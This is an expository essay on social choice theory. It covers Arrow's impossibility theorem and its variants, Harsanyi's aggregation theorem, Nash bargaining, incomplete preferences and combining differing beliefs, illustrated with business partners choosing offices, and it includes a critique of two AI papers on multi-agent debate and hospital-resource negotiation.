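This is a strange sort of indifference. An extra dollar with office A would not end Sam's opposition to it, so the firm would remain "indifferent" between the sweetened A and B. By the sweetening test it has a preference gap. Nor can we explain the pattern as a failure to notice small differences. Such a failure gives rise to a semiorder, in which the group registers a difference only above some threshold. Blair and Pollak, in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, show that Arrow's result still holds for semiorders. (This requires at least four options, since with three options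 every oligarchy's preferences fit the definition.)

An even weaker requirement is that the group's preferences be acyclic, meaning that its strict preferences never form a circle. Some rules that meet this requirement give nobody a veto. Suppose ten members are choosing among three options, and the group prefers one option to another exactly when at least seven members do. A cycle would need three group preferences, each shared by at least seven members, which makes at least 21 individual preferences. But each member's preferences are transitive, so each member can share at most two of the three, which makes at most 20. The group's preferences therefore cannot form a cycle, and no single member can block the other nine.

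The protection weakens as options are added. With ten options, each member of a group of ten can agree with nine of the ten links in a cycle. A threshold of nine votes would allow that cycle, so the group would have to require unanimity, which gives every member a veto. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (1982) extends this to every rule that meets Arrow's remaining conditions. It shows that when there are more options than members, some member can veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions, and that the share of pairs that some member can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

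The seven-vote rule also leaves many ties, and one member's change of mind often won't break them. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein (1972), in *General possibility theorems for group decisions*, considered rules that meet an extra condition, positive responsiveness, which prevents this. If the group finds A at least as good as B, and one member then shifts towards A while nobody shifts away, the group must strictly prefer A. Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, restate the result. If a rule is acyclic for all combinations of rankings and meets the Pareto condition, independence and positive responsiveness, then some member is a vetoer, though not necessarily decisive. Whenever a vetoer prefers any A to any B, the group finds A at least as good as B.

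The theorem applies only to groups of at least four members. Three partners choosing among A, B and C can avoid its conclusion by protecting one option, say B. A rival beats B only if all three partners vote for it, and ties with B if two do, while the majority decides between A and C. This rule produces no cycles, and any partner can be outvoted on the choice between A and C.

### The veto committee

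Weymark weakened social ordering the other way, keeping full transitivity but allowing the group to leave some pairs of options unranked. If there are at least three options and finitely many members, and the rule satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and the Pareto condition, then there is exactly one oligarchy. When all the oligarchs prefer A to B, so does the group. When any one of them prefers A to B, the group does not rank B at least as high as A. So if two oligarchs have opposite preferences about a pair, the group leaves it unranked.

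The theorem leaves open who the oligarchs are. They could be two partners in a firm of fifty, or a single dictator. Weymark therefore adds anonymity, which requires that the group's ranking not depend on which member holds which ranking. Then everyone must be an oligarch. He also strengthens the Pareto condition, so that the group prefers A to B if at least one member does and no member prefers B. Exactly one rule meets all these conditions: the group finds A at least as good as B if and only if every member does.

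A group that follows this rule, and stays where it is when it has no preference, is a veto committee. It moves from B to A when someone gains and nobody objects. If a rule works for all rankings, respects unanimity, compares options two at a time, treats members alike and never contradicts itself, Arrow's theorem implies that it can't be complete. The veto committee's rule is the only one that meets these conditions. Gibbard's version, which has ties in place of gaps, makes little difference to what the group does. As Weymark points out, if no member is indifferent between any two options, both versions pick out the same set of unbeaten options.

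Sharing power more equally by giving more members a veto can leave the group unable to rank more pairs of options. If each member is independently and equally likely to prefer either option in a pair, two members agree half the time, three agree a quarter of the time, and ten agree once in 512 times. Real members agree more often than this, but adding a veto can never reduce the number of unranked pairs. A group with a dictator leaves a pair unranked only if the dictator is indifferent between the two options.

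The gaps also give influence to whoever chooses the starting point. If Ruth, Sam and Tom each have a veto, the firm will stay in whichever of the three offices it leases first. The broker can no longer charge them for a round trip of swaps, because all three partners would have to approve each one. But Ruth can still get office A, by signing the first lease instead of setting the order of the votes.

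### Numbers nobody can compare

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, so they ignore how strong each preference is. If Ruth slightly prefers A to B and Sam strongly prefers B to A, the rule receives the same information as it would if Ruth's preference were strong and Sam's slight. The theorem might seem to result from this missing information, which would be a reason to replace the rankings with utilities.

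The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when we know each person's utilities but cannot compare them between people. Suppose Ruth's utilities are 10 for A and 0 for B, and Sam's are 4 for A and 5 for B. The totals are 14 for A and 5 for B. Multiplying Sam's numbers by 100 changes nothing about his preferences, but the totals become 410 for A and 500 for B. If there is no fact about how Sam's unit compares with Ruth's, the group's preference must be the same under both sets of numbers.

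Independence makes the extra information useless. With only two options, we can rescale anyone's utilities so that the better option has 1 and the worse has 0, which leaves only which one the person prefers. Intensity appears only with a third option. From Sam's utilities we can learn that the step from A up to C matters ten times as much to him as the step from C up to B, but a rule that compares only two options at a time cannot use this.

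If we can compare people's utilities, many rules become available. A group may rank options by the sum of its members' utilities, or by the utility of its worst-off member. These rankings are complete and transitive, and they compare any two options without reference to a third.

Grades are a less demanding alternative. The partners could grade each office as excellent, good, fair, poor or terrible, and the firm could rank the offices by median grade.

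| | Ruth | Sam | Tom | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | terrible | good | good |
| B | fair | good | poor | fair |
| C | poor | poor | excellent | poor |

The partners' rankings haven't changed, but the firm now has a clear order, and its ranking of A and B won't change if someone regrades C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of members is odd. The encyclopedia also quotes a 2012 interview in which Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover grading.

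But the method still depends on a comparison between people, because Ruth's "good" has to mean roughly what Tom's does. If the members may have very different standards for the same grade, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies again.

### Two appeals to the theorem in AI research

Researchers who build groups of language models have begun to cite Arrow. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) surveys systems in which several models discuss a problem and then return one answer. It treats each agent's answer as its preference and the system's answer as the aggregate, and infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal decision process exists.

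The theorem doesn't support this. An agent that proposes an answer has not ranked the alternatives, and the system has to return one answer, not a ranking. More importantly, the problems in Tillmann's survey mostly come from benchmarks with known correct answers, so a process is better if it is right more often. Arrow's conditions don't involve accuracy, and in any finite list of processes, at least one has the highest accuracy on a given benchmark.

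Condorcet's jury theorem is a better guide to such cases. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority on a yes-or-no question is right 78% of the time, and this approaches 100% as more such agents are added. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain may be much smaller. But this is an empirical problem about correlated errors, and Tillmann himself says that benchmark results can show which mechanisms are better.

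Tillmann's account of how these systems decide fits the theory better. Most use a majority vote, a judge or consensus, which he defines as nobody disagreeing with the proposed solution. A group that needs consensus is a veto committee. Tillmann notes that systems can deadlock without a way to break ties, and that in almost all the papers he reviewed, discussion stops after a fixed number of rounds.

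In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) make a stronger claim about a negotiation in which two agents divide a hospital's scarce resources among eight patients. The standard version has three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots a week, 80 hours of nursing, and limited stocks of two medicines. One agent follows an ethical theory, and the software gives it passages from a classic text, such as Mill for utilitarianism or Rawls for the view that the worst-off come first. The other is either a baseline agent with no such guidance or a biased one told to favour patients by race, age, sex, wealth and citizenship. After three rounds of argument, each agent submits a final allocation.

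The researchers ran 600 debates with the open models LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, using 50 groups of patients, six ethical theories and both kinds of opponent. They scored each patient by the share of their needs for which the allocation provided anything at all. One of the six measures of fairness is the lowest score in the group, which a follower of Rawls should try to raise. Its averages for five of the theories were as follows.

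| Theory of the aligned agent | Aligned agent | Baseline opponent | Aligned agent | Biased opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the worse-off) | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The aligned agent always left the worst-off patient better provided for than its opponent did, and it always did worse against the biased opponent than against the baseline. The Rawlsian agent ranked only fourth of five on the Rawlsian measure.

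Chaki and colleagues conclude that the agents can together reach fair allocations that neither would have reached alone, and that Arrow's theorem explains why these allocations don't become fully fair. The averages offer little support for the first claim. They cover the two agents' separate final allocations and include no score for a joint allocation and no first-round scores for comparison.

The second claim fails because Arrow's conditions don't hold in the experiment. The theorem is about fixed rules that turn every combination of individual rankings into a group ranking. The experiment has no fixed rule, as the researchers stress, and its agents submit allocations, not rankings. The fairness measures also add up and compare different patients' scores, and Arrow excluded such comparisons between people. Once a hospital accepts those scores and picks one of the six measures, it has a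 complete and transitive ranking of all allocations, with at least one ranked highest.

There may be no allocation that is best by all six measures. This has been proved for a simpler problem about sharing a cake, where the utilitarian solution gives the whole cake to one person and the Rawlsian solution requires that someone else get a slice. But this is a conflict between two aims, and deriving it doesn't require Arrow's theorem.

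The ethical theories themselves could be the voters, since Arrow's framework allows criteria to take the place of people. However, the philosopher Susan Hurley has argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way. For a given group of patients, each of the six measures yields one fixed ranking of the allocations, so there is no reason to require a rule that could handle every ranking the measures might have had. Whether Arrow's other conditions conflict when only some rankings are possible must be worked out separately for each kind of problem. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, by Le Breton and Weymark, surveys work on this question for economic choices, to which the sharing of hospital resources is closely related.

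In one debate that the paper prints in full, the poor result has a simpler explanation, which is that the agents promised more of one medicine than the hospital had. By the second round they had agreed on the beds, the ventilator and the surgery, but they kept promising the medicine to more patients. The hospital had 45 units, and their final allocations used 50 and 53. The aligned agent's first proposal had stayed within the limits and met at least half of every patient's needs. The hospital could not have carried out its last proposal, which would have met only a quarter of the worst-off patient's needs.

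## Harsanyi's theorem and weighted sums of utility

Adding up the members' utilities is an old way to form a group's preferences. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it based on coherence. He required the group to handle risk as coherently as its members do and to be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He showed that such a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

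Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem for lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. Its core version has three conditions:

- Each member's preferences over the lotteries are coherent, so they fit an expected utility.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries are coherent too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

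Write U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p) for the members' expected utilities from a lottery p, and W(p) for the group's. Then there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant doesn't affect the group's choices, but the weights do, and the three conditions allow them to be negative. For example, a firm whose preferences are always the opposite of Sam's meets all three. Strict Pareto excludes such firms by requiring the group to prefer p to q whenever at least one member prefers p to q and nobody prefers q to p. With this addition, we can choose weights that are all positive.

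The shared probabilities are essential, because the theorem generally fails when members disagree about how likely the outcomes are.

### Why the group has to add

The proof has two steps. Suppose two lotteries each give Ruth an expected utility of 6 and Sam an expected utility of 5. Both partners are indifferent between them, so the firm is too. The firm's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the partners' utilities for it.

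Now suppose a coin toss decides which of two lotteries the firm plays. Expected utility is an average, so the toss is worth halfway between the two lotteries to Ruth, to Sam, and to the firm, which also maximizes expected utility. The same reasoning applies to any other odds. The firm's utility must therefore rise in a straight line as the partners' utilities rise. Each partner's weight is the amount that one extra unit of their utility adds to the firm's, and it stays the same however well off Ruth and Sam already are.

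To see this at work, suppose Tom has retired, and Ruth and Sam are choosing among three new offices.

| | Ruth's utility | Sam's utility |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 10 |
| F | 6 | 6 |

Ruth's 6 for office F means that she is indifferent between F and a lottery with a 60% chance of D and a 40% chance of E.

Suppose the firm has settled only that D and E are equally good. By independence, a coin toss between D and E is as good for the firm as either office. The toss gives each partner an expected utility of 5, and F gives each partner 6. Both partners prefer F to the toss, so the firm must prefer F to the toss and therefore to D and E. The formula gives the same answer. Indifference between D and E means that the partners have equal weights, and with weights of 1 the totals are 10 each for D and E and 12 for F.

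The firm could have started with different weights. If Ruth's weight is 3 and Sam's is 1, the totals are 30, 10 and 24, and the firm chooses D. If the weights are reversed, it chooses E. The firm is coherent and satisfies strict Pareto with either of these weightings, as it is with the original one.

### Arrow's theorem and the choice of weights

Harsanyi's result is consistent with Arrow's because Harsanyi took a single set of preferences as given, while Arrow was looking for a rule that covers every combination of rankings. Arrow's independence condition links the group's choices in one combination to its choices in another. Harsanyi's theorem puts no restriction on the weights the firm would have used if Sam had wanted something else, so the firm may pick new weights for every new set of preferences.

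Even for one set of preferences, the weights mean little until we fix the scale of each member's utilities. Doubling all of Sam's utilities doesn't change his preferences, including those over lotteries. But with weights of 1, the totals become 10 for D, 20 for E and 18 for F, so the firm switches from F to E. The firm has to halve Sam's weight to keep its original choice.

Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem for a rule that must handle every combination of utility functions. It assumes Arrow's independence condition, restated for utilities, so the group's ranking of A and B can't change unless someone's utility for A or B does. The weights must then be the same for every combination. This answers one objection to Harsanyi, that a rule whose weights change with the utilities isn't utilitarian.

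Fixed weights make sense only if we can compare the members' units of utility. Otherwise Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem applies, and the only weighted sums left are those that give zero weight to everyone except a dictator.

Weighing one person's gain against another's loss doesn't require knowing who is better off. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) show that a group whose ranking depends only on its members' utilities satisfies the independence axiom exactly when its ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each person's. These changes don't affect whether Ruth gains more than Sam loses, but they can change which of them counts as better off. If the group must also treat its members alike, so that swapping their utilities doesn't change the ranking, all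 the weights are equal.

One way to fix the scales is to set each member's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. For D, E and F, this leaves the partners with equal weights, and the firm chooses F. Adding an office G, worth 0 to Ruth and −30 to Sam on the original scales, widens Sam's range from 10 to 40, so each of his original units then counts for a quarter as much as one of Ruth's.

| | Ruth, rescaled | Sam, rescaled | Total |
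|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm now takes D, even though neither partner wants G. If the firm rescales the utilities whenever the list changes, a broker can add G, charge the firm for moving from F to D, then withdraw G and charge it for moving back. The firm can prevent this by fixing its weights permanently, for instance in a contract between the partners.

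Harsanyi largely left the weights to the value judgments of whoever evaluates the outcomes. The web article *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* restates the theorem for an AI that acts on behalf of many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The AI maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights, so the AI's designers must get them from another source.

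### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed he had found a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not be a sum of welfare.

Mongin and Pivato explain the objection with a gamble. Suppose Ruth would rather have $500 for certain than an even chance of $1,000. Her utilities might then be 0 for nothing, 6 for $500 and 10 for $1,000. The first $500 adds 6 units and the second adds only 4, but this doesn't show that the first does more for her. The numbers only represent her choice, which may have come from a dislike of risk.

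If we cube the expected utility of every lottery, the lotteries stay in Ruth's order. The three sums of money now have the values 0, 216 and 1,000, so the second $500 seems to do more for her than the first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem singles out the original numbers only because they let us evaluate a lottery by averaging. Sen saw no reason why a measure of welfare must have that property.

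The difference between utility and welfare could affect how we interpret the group's choices. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives Ruth a welfare of 100 and Sam 0, and another gives each of them 36. The first policy produces more total welfare, 100 compared with 72, but the second produces more total utility, 12 compared with 10. A group that followed Harsanyi's formula with equal weights would choose the second policy, so it would not be utilitarian in the usual sense of maximizing total welfare.

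Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that words such as "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory. Bentham and Mill could say that one life was going better than another, but their usage did not settle which of several possible scales they meant. She concludes that Harsanyi was entitled to make the word precise by choosing the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". But she agrees with the critics that Harsanyi derived only a weighted sum. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, likewise calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian".

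Mongin and Pivato think some critics have claimed too much. The axioms don't establish that utility measures welfare, but that doesn't mean utility fails to measure it, and further axioms could connect the two.

This dispute doesn't affect the group's coherence, because the group makes the same choices whatever we call the quantity it adds up. It does matter to someone who wants to infer from those choices that the members are doing as well as possible.

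### One parking space

The new office comes with one parking space, which Ruth and Sam want equally. Having it is worth 1 to each of them, and not having it is worth 0. The firm can give it to Ruth outright or toss a coin for it.

| | Heads | Tails | Ruth's expected utility | Sam's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ruth | Ruth 1, Sam 0 | Ruth 1, Sam 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss for it | Ruth 1, Sam 0 | Ruth 0, Sam 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

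With equal weights, both plans have a total of 1, so the firm is indifferent between them. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a similar example against Harsanyi. He thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance, and concluded that society's preferences should not be required to maximize an expected utility.

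The independence axiom rules out a preference for the toss. The firm has no reason to favour either partner, so it is indifferent between giving the space to Ruth and giving it to Sam. If each option is mixed half and half with giving the space to Ruth, the first still gives it to Ruth for certain, and the second becomes the coin toss. Under independence, the firm must be indifferent between these mixtures too.

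A much weaker condition leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the firm accepts only that two plans are equally good whenever their results are equally good on heads and equally good on tails. The plans above have the same result on heads. On tails they differ only in who has the space, which makes no difference to an impartial firm. As Mongin and Pivato point out, the firm must again be indifferent. To value the toss, it has to care about something other than the final results.

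A firm that prefers the toss may also have trouble stopping. Suppose it pays a dollar to toss the coin, and the coin lands heads. The firm can give the space to Ruth or pay another dollar to toss again. If it ignores the toss it has already made, it is in the same position as before, so it pays, and it will pay again after the next toss.

In a similar example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother would rather draw lots for a present than choose which of her two children gets it. She can sensibly refuse to draw again, because both children have had their chance. But her refusal depends on what has already happened. She avoids the money pump by treating "my daughter gets it after a fair draw" as different from "my daughter gets it because I said so".

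This suggests that we can keep Harsanyi's theorem by counting fairness as part of the outcomes. Suppose each partner gains an extra 0.1 from a fair procedure, whoever wins. The toss then has a total utility of 1.2, and the firm prefers it without violating independence. After the toss, the winner already has the space by a fair procedure, so another toss would add nothing.

The partners themselves must care about the fairness, though. If neither does, both are indifferent between "Ruth gets it after a toss" and "Ruth gets it by decree", and Pareto indifference requires the firm to be indifferent too. The redescription also fits poorly with Harsanyi's conditions, which cover all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that yields "Ruth gets it after a fair toss" with certainty. It is hard to say what that lottery would be. The redescription can also be abused in the same way as redescribed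 histories and hidden states.

In one of his two replies to Diamond's example, Harsanyi argued in 1975 that people who judge on behalf of society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since the example is meant to test whether those standards apply to society.

Harsanyi's other reply was that Diamond had left out an earlier lottery. Before Ruth and Sam knew who they would be, each could have turned out to be either of them. From that standpoint, giving the space to Ruth already offers everyone an equal chance, and a coin toss adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato note a response by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that lotteries over who one is and lotteries over what happens need not obey the same axioms. The response seems right for the parking space, because Sam already knows who he is and can't benefit now from a chance he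 might have had of being Ruth.

A group that cares about equal results instead of equal chances runs into a different problem, which Mongin and Pivato illustrate with the following numbers. Each row is a bonus scheme, and a coin toss decides who gets the larger share.

| | Lower utility | Higher utility | Each partner's expected utility | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme | 9 | 81 | 45 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
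| Second scheme | 25 | 64 | 44.5 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

Both partners prefer the first scheme. A firm that dislikes inequality might score each result by adding the square roots of the partners' utilities, so that gains to the worse-off partner count for more. It would then choose the second scheme. This firm is coherent, since it maximizes the expected value of its score, but it overrules the partners' unanimous preference.

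By Harsanyi's theorem, a more sophisticated score would not solve the problem. If a group cares about equality in a way that a weighted sum of its members' utilities cannot express, its preferences must violate either the Pareto conditions or one of the axioms of expected utility.

### Multiplying the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining that handles the parking space differently. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. For every possible agreement, we calculate each party's gain over that point and multiply the gains. The solution is the agreement with the highest product.

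Suppose nobody gets the parking space if the partners don't agree. If the firm gives it to Ruth, the product of the partners' gains is 1 × 0 = 0. If the firm tosses a coin, each partner's expected gain is 0.5 and the product is 0.25, so the toss is better. The firm has to average over heads and tails before multiplying. If it multiplied first, the toss would also score 0, because one partner gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

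Nash's method also avoids the problem of scales. If the disagreement point is worth 0 to both partners, the products for the three offices are 0 for D, 0 for E and 36 for F. Doubling Sam's utilities doubles every product, so F still has the highest. The partners don't have to compare their units, but they do have to agree on what would happen if they made no deal. The firm's ranking of any two options therefore depends on a third, the disagreement point, which is how the method escapes Arrow's theorem.

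It also gives an advantage to whoever has the better alternative. Suppose Sam could work from home, which is worth 4 to him, while Ruth's alternative is still worth 0. Office F now has a product of 6 × 2 = 12. A lottery with a 75% chance of F and a 25% chance of E gives Ruth an expected utility of 4.5 and Sam 7, so its product is 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. The firm therefore prefers this lottery to both F and E. No expected-utility maximizer can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes, because an average is never higher than all of the numbers in it.

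Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, built a broader approach on the same idea in a 2022 series of posts on geometric rationality. A geometric average multiplies numbers and takes a root, so for two members with equal weights it is the square root of the product of their utilities. When utilities are measured from the disagreement point, this average ranks the options exactly as Nash's product does. Garrabrant accepts that a group that averages its members' utilities this way will violate the independence axiom, and he considers fairness between members a reason to give up the axiom.

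When all lotteries are available, the agreement with the highest product of gains also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which each member's weight is one divided by his or her gain from that agreement. With a disagreement point of 0, office F gives Ruth and Sam gains of 6 each, so their weights are equal. If we double Sam's utilities, his gain becomes 12 and his weight halves, which cancels the doubling in the weighted sum.

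The partners could therefore use Nash's method once to choose their weights and then keep those weights for all later decisions. The firm would be coherent from then on, but when two claims were equal, it would be indifferent between tossing a coin and simply picking one. If it instead maximized the product again for each decision, it would continue to value fair chances and violate independence.

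### When the members have preference gaps

Harsanyi assumed that every member can rank every pair of lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, dropped this assumption for the members and for the group. They use a set of utility functions to describe someone who cannot rank every pair. She finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, she cannot rank the two.

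The traveller who is torn between Austin and Boston might have one utility function that gives Austin 10 and Boston 6, and another that gives Austin 6 and Boston 10. Her companion has no gaps in his preferences, and gives Austin 0 and Boston 5. With equal weights, the couple's totals are 10 for Austin and 11 for Boston using her first function, and 6 for Austin and 15 for Boston using her second.

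| | Austin | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Her first function plus his | 10 | 11 |
| Her second function plus his | 6 | 15 |

Both totals favour Boston, so the couple can rank the two cities even though she cannot. If he gave Boston only 3, the first total would favour Austin by 10 to 9. The couple would then be unable to rank the cities either, unless they chose one of her functions over the other.

Danan and colleagues show that the general case has this form. If the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, then, under a technical condition, the group's preferences are those given by a set of weighted sums. Each sum takes one function from every member's set and gives it a weight of zero or more. The group's choices depend on which functions it takes as well as on the weights, so this result leaves even more open than Harsanyi's theorem does.

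A group's preferences can be more or less complete than its members'. If the group uses one utility function for each member and one set of weights, its preferences are complete even when no member's are. If it instead considers every possible set of weights, it follows the veto committee's rule and finds A at least as good as B only when every member does. Its preferences can then be incomplete even when every member's are complete.

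Danan (2022) shows in *Partial Utilitarianism* that if a group uses one fixed rule for all possible members, the rule cannot satisfy Pareto indifference, Arrow's independence condition, completeness and the independence axiom together, unless the group is indifferent between everything.

To see why, suppose every member is torn between A and B, with utility functions ranging from favouring A by 10 units to favouring B by 10. Swapping A and B leaves this range unchanged, so a group with complete preferences must be indifferent. Danan derives from the axioms that the group must still be indifferent if the members' ranges narrow within those limits, even if they shrink to a single value and everyone prefers A by 3 units. Whatever the members prefer, some balanced range is wide enough to contain it, so the group is always indifferent.

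The group can keep the independence axiom but leave some pairs of options unranked, by preferring A to B only when every weighted sum in some set is higher for A. It can instead keep completeness and violate independence, by judging each option by its lowest sum in the set. Danan also suggests applying the two methods in order, so that the group uses the lowest sums only when the weighted sums rank two options differently.

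A group can sometimes find a best option even when its ranking has gaps. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, considers people who have definite utilities for each kind of good but no settled way to weigh one kind against another. Suppose a town has fixed stocks of food and medicine to share out. A planner can compare what different people gain from food, and what they gain from medicine, but leaves open how much food matters relative to medicine.

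The planner cannot rank a plan that divides the food well and the medicine badly against one that does the reverse. But the best division of the food is the same however much food matters, and so is the best division of the medicine. If each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's utility than the last, and the benefit of food does not depend on how much medicine they have, exactly one allocation is best under all the planner's weighted sums. When the benefits of different goods depend on each other, there can be several best allocations, though Mandler shows they are still a vanishingly small share of all possible allocations.

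## Groups whose members differ in beliefs or patience

Harsanyi's theorem applies only when the members agree on the probabilities, and Ruth and Sam sometimes disagree about them. They are thinking of moving the firm to a new building. The city will soon lay a railway along either the north or the south side of the building. Ruth has picked a room on the north side and Sam has picked one on the south, each expecting their own side to stay quiet. Compared with not moving, a quiet room is worth 1 to either partner and a room beside the railway is worth −5.

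| Railway | Ruth | Sam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| South side | 1 | −5 | −2 |
| North side | −5 | 1 | −2 |

Ruth and Sam are business partners deciding whether to move their firm. Ruth gains 1 from the move if the railway goes south and loses 5 if it doesn't, while Sam's payoffs are the reverse. Ruth is 90% sure that the railway will go south, so she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from the move. Sam gives the southern route only a 10% chance, so he also expects 0.4. Both partners therefore want to move. But if the firm weights their payoffs equally, the average is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 wherever the railway goes, so the firm will refuse to move, whatever probability it assigns to the southern route.

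Unequal weights seldom help. If Ruth's weight is w and Sam's is 1 − w, the move is worth 6w − 5 to the firm when the railway goes south and 1 − 6w when it goes north. Both values are negative when w is between 1/6 and 5/6. Outside that range the firm can agree to move, but only if its beliefs also lean heavily towards the favoured partner's. Even if it adopts Ruth's 90% probability that the railway goes south, it must give her more than 11/12 of the weight to agree to the move.

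### Why the group cannot find a probability

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to agents who form their own probabilities. Such an agent assigns a utility to every outcome and a probability to every event, and it prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Suppose a group and all its members have preferences of this kind, and the members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. If the members' utilities are varied enough and the group meets the Pareto condition, the group's preferences must be those of one member, a dictator.

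Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a version of this in 1979 for groups that combine beliefs and utilities separately. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish followed in 1989 with a result about two people, and Philippe Mongin proved one in Savage's framework in 1995.

A simple case shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose only Ruth cares about one prize and only Sam cares about another. The firm must choose whether to award Ruth's prize if the railway goes south or if a roulette wheel stops in a zone that both partners consider 80% likely. Ruth prefers the railway and Sam is indifferent, so under strict Pareto the firm must also prefer the railway, which means its probability that the railway goes south is above 80%. Now suppose the firm must choose whether to award Sam's prize if the railway goes south or if the wheel stops in a zone that both consider 20% likely.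 Sam prefers the wheel and Ruth is indifferent, so the firm's probability for south must also be below 20%, which contradicts the first result.

The conflict arises only if Ruth and Sam differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. If they had the same utilities, the firm could average their probabilities, and if they had the same probabilities, it could add up their utilities as Harsanyi proposed.

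The firm could avoid using a single probability by becoming a veto committee. It would then move to the new building because both partners want to, but it would have preference gaps wherever they disagree. It could also keep a range of probabilities, but this doesn't help the equally weighted firm, which loses 2 under every probability in the range. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a broad class of groups whose preferences use the members' beliefs more flexibly than Savage's model allows. It is still hard for such a group to respect every unanimous preference without ignoring one of its members.

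### Agreeing for opposite reasons

It isn't obvious that the firm should respect this unanimous preference, since the partners agree on the move only because each expects the other to get the railway.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, made this into a general objection. The Pareto condition applies whenever people share a preference, even if their reasons for it differ. He called agreement without shared reasons spurious unanimity and argued that it need not bind the group. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

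The railway numbers come from a similar example by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to a duel in which one of them will die. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. If they held similar beliefs, there would be no duel. The paper concludes only that their agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that society should stop them.

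Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to acts whose outcomes have the same probabilities for every member. If all the members are indifferent between two such acts, the group must be too. Provided that events can be divided as finely as we like, this restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The impossibility result no longer applies, and a group can combine both tastes and beliefs.

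The utilities must add up because Harsanyi's theorem applies to the acts on which everyone agrees about the probabilities. The same condition also determines how to combine beliefs. Suppose every member gives some event a probability of one half, but the group thinks it more likely. Take two outcomes, one of which the group prefers. One act yields the better outcome if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't, and another act reverses them. Every member is indifferent between the two acts, since both give an even chance of each outcome, but the group prefers the first. This violates the condition, so the group must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends the argument to events on which the members disagree.

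The group can use different weights for beliefs and for utilities. If Ruth has studied the city's plans, the firm can rely mostly on her probabilities while giving her comfort no more weight than Sam's. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not specify the weights.

The restriction may not go far enough when members have private information. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses bets on a horse race to discuss a problem that Mongin and Pivato named complementary ignorance. Suppose such a race has three evenly matched horses, and Ruth learns that horse 1 is lame while Sam learns that horse 2 is.

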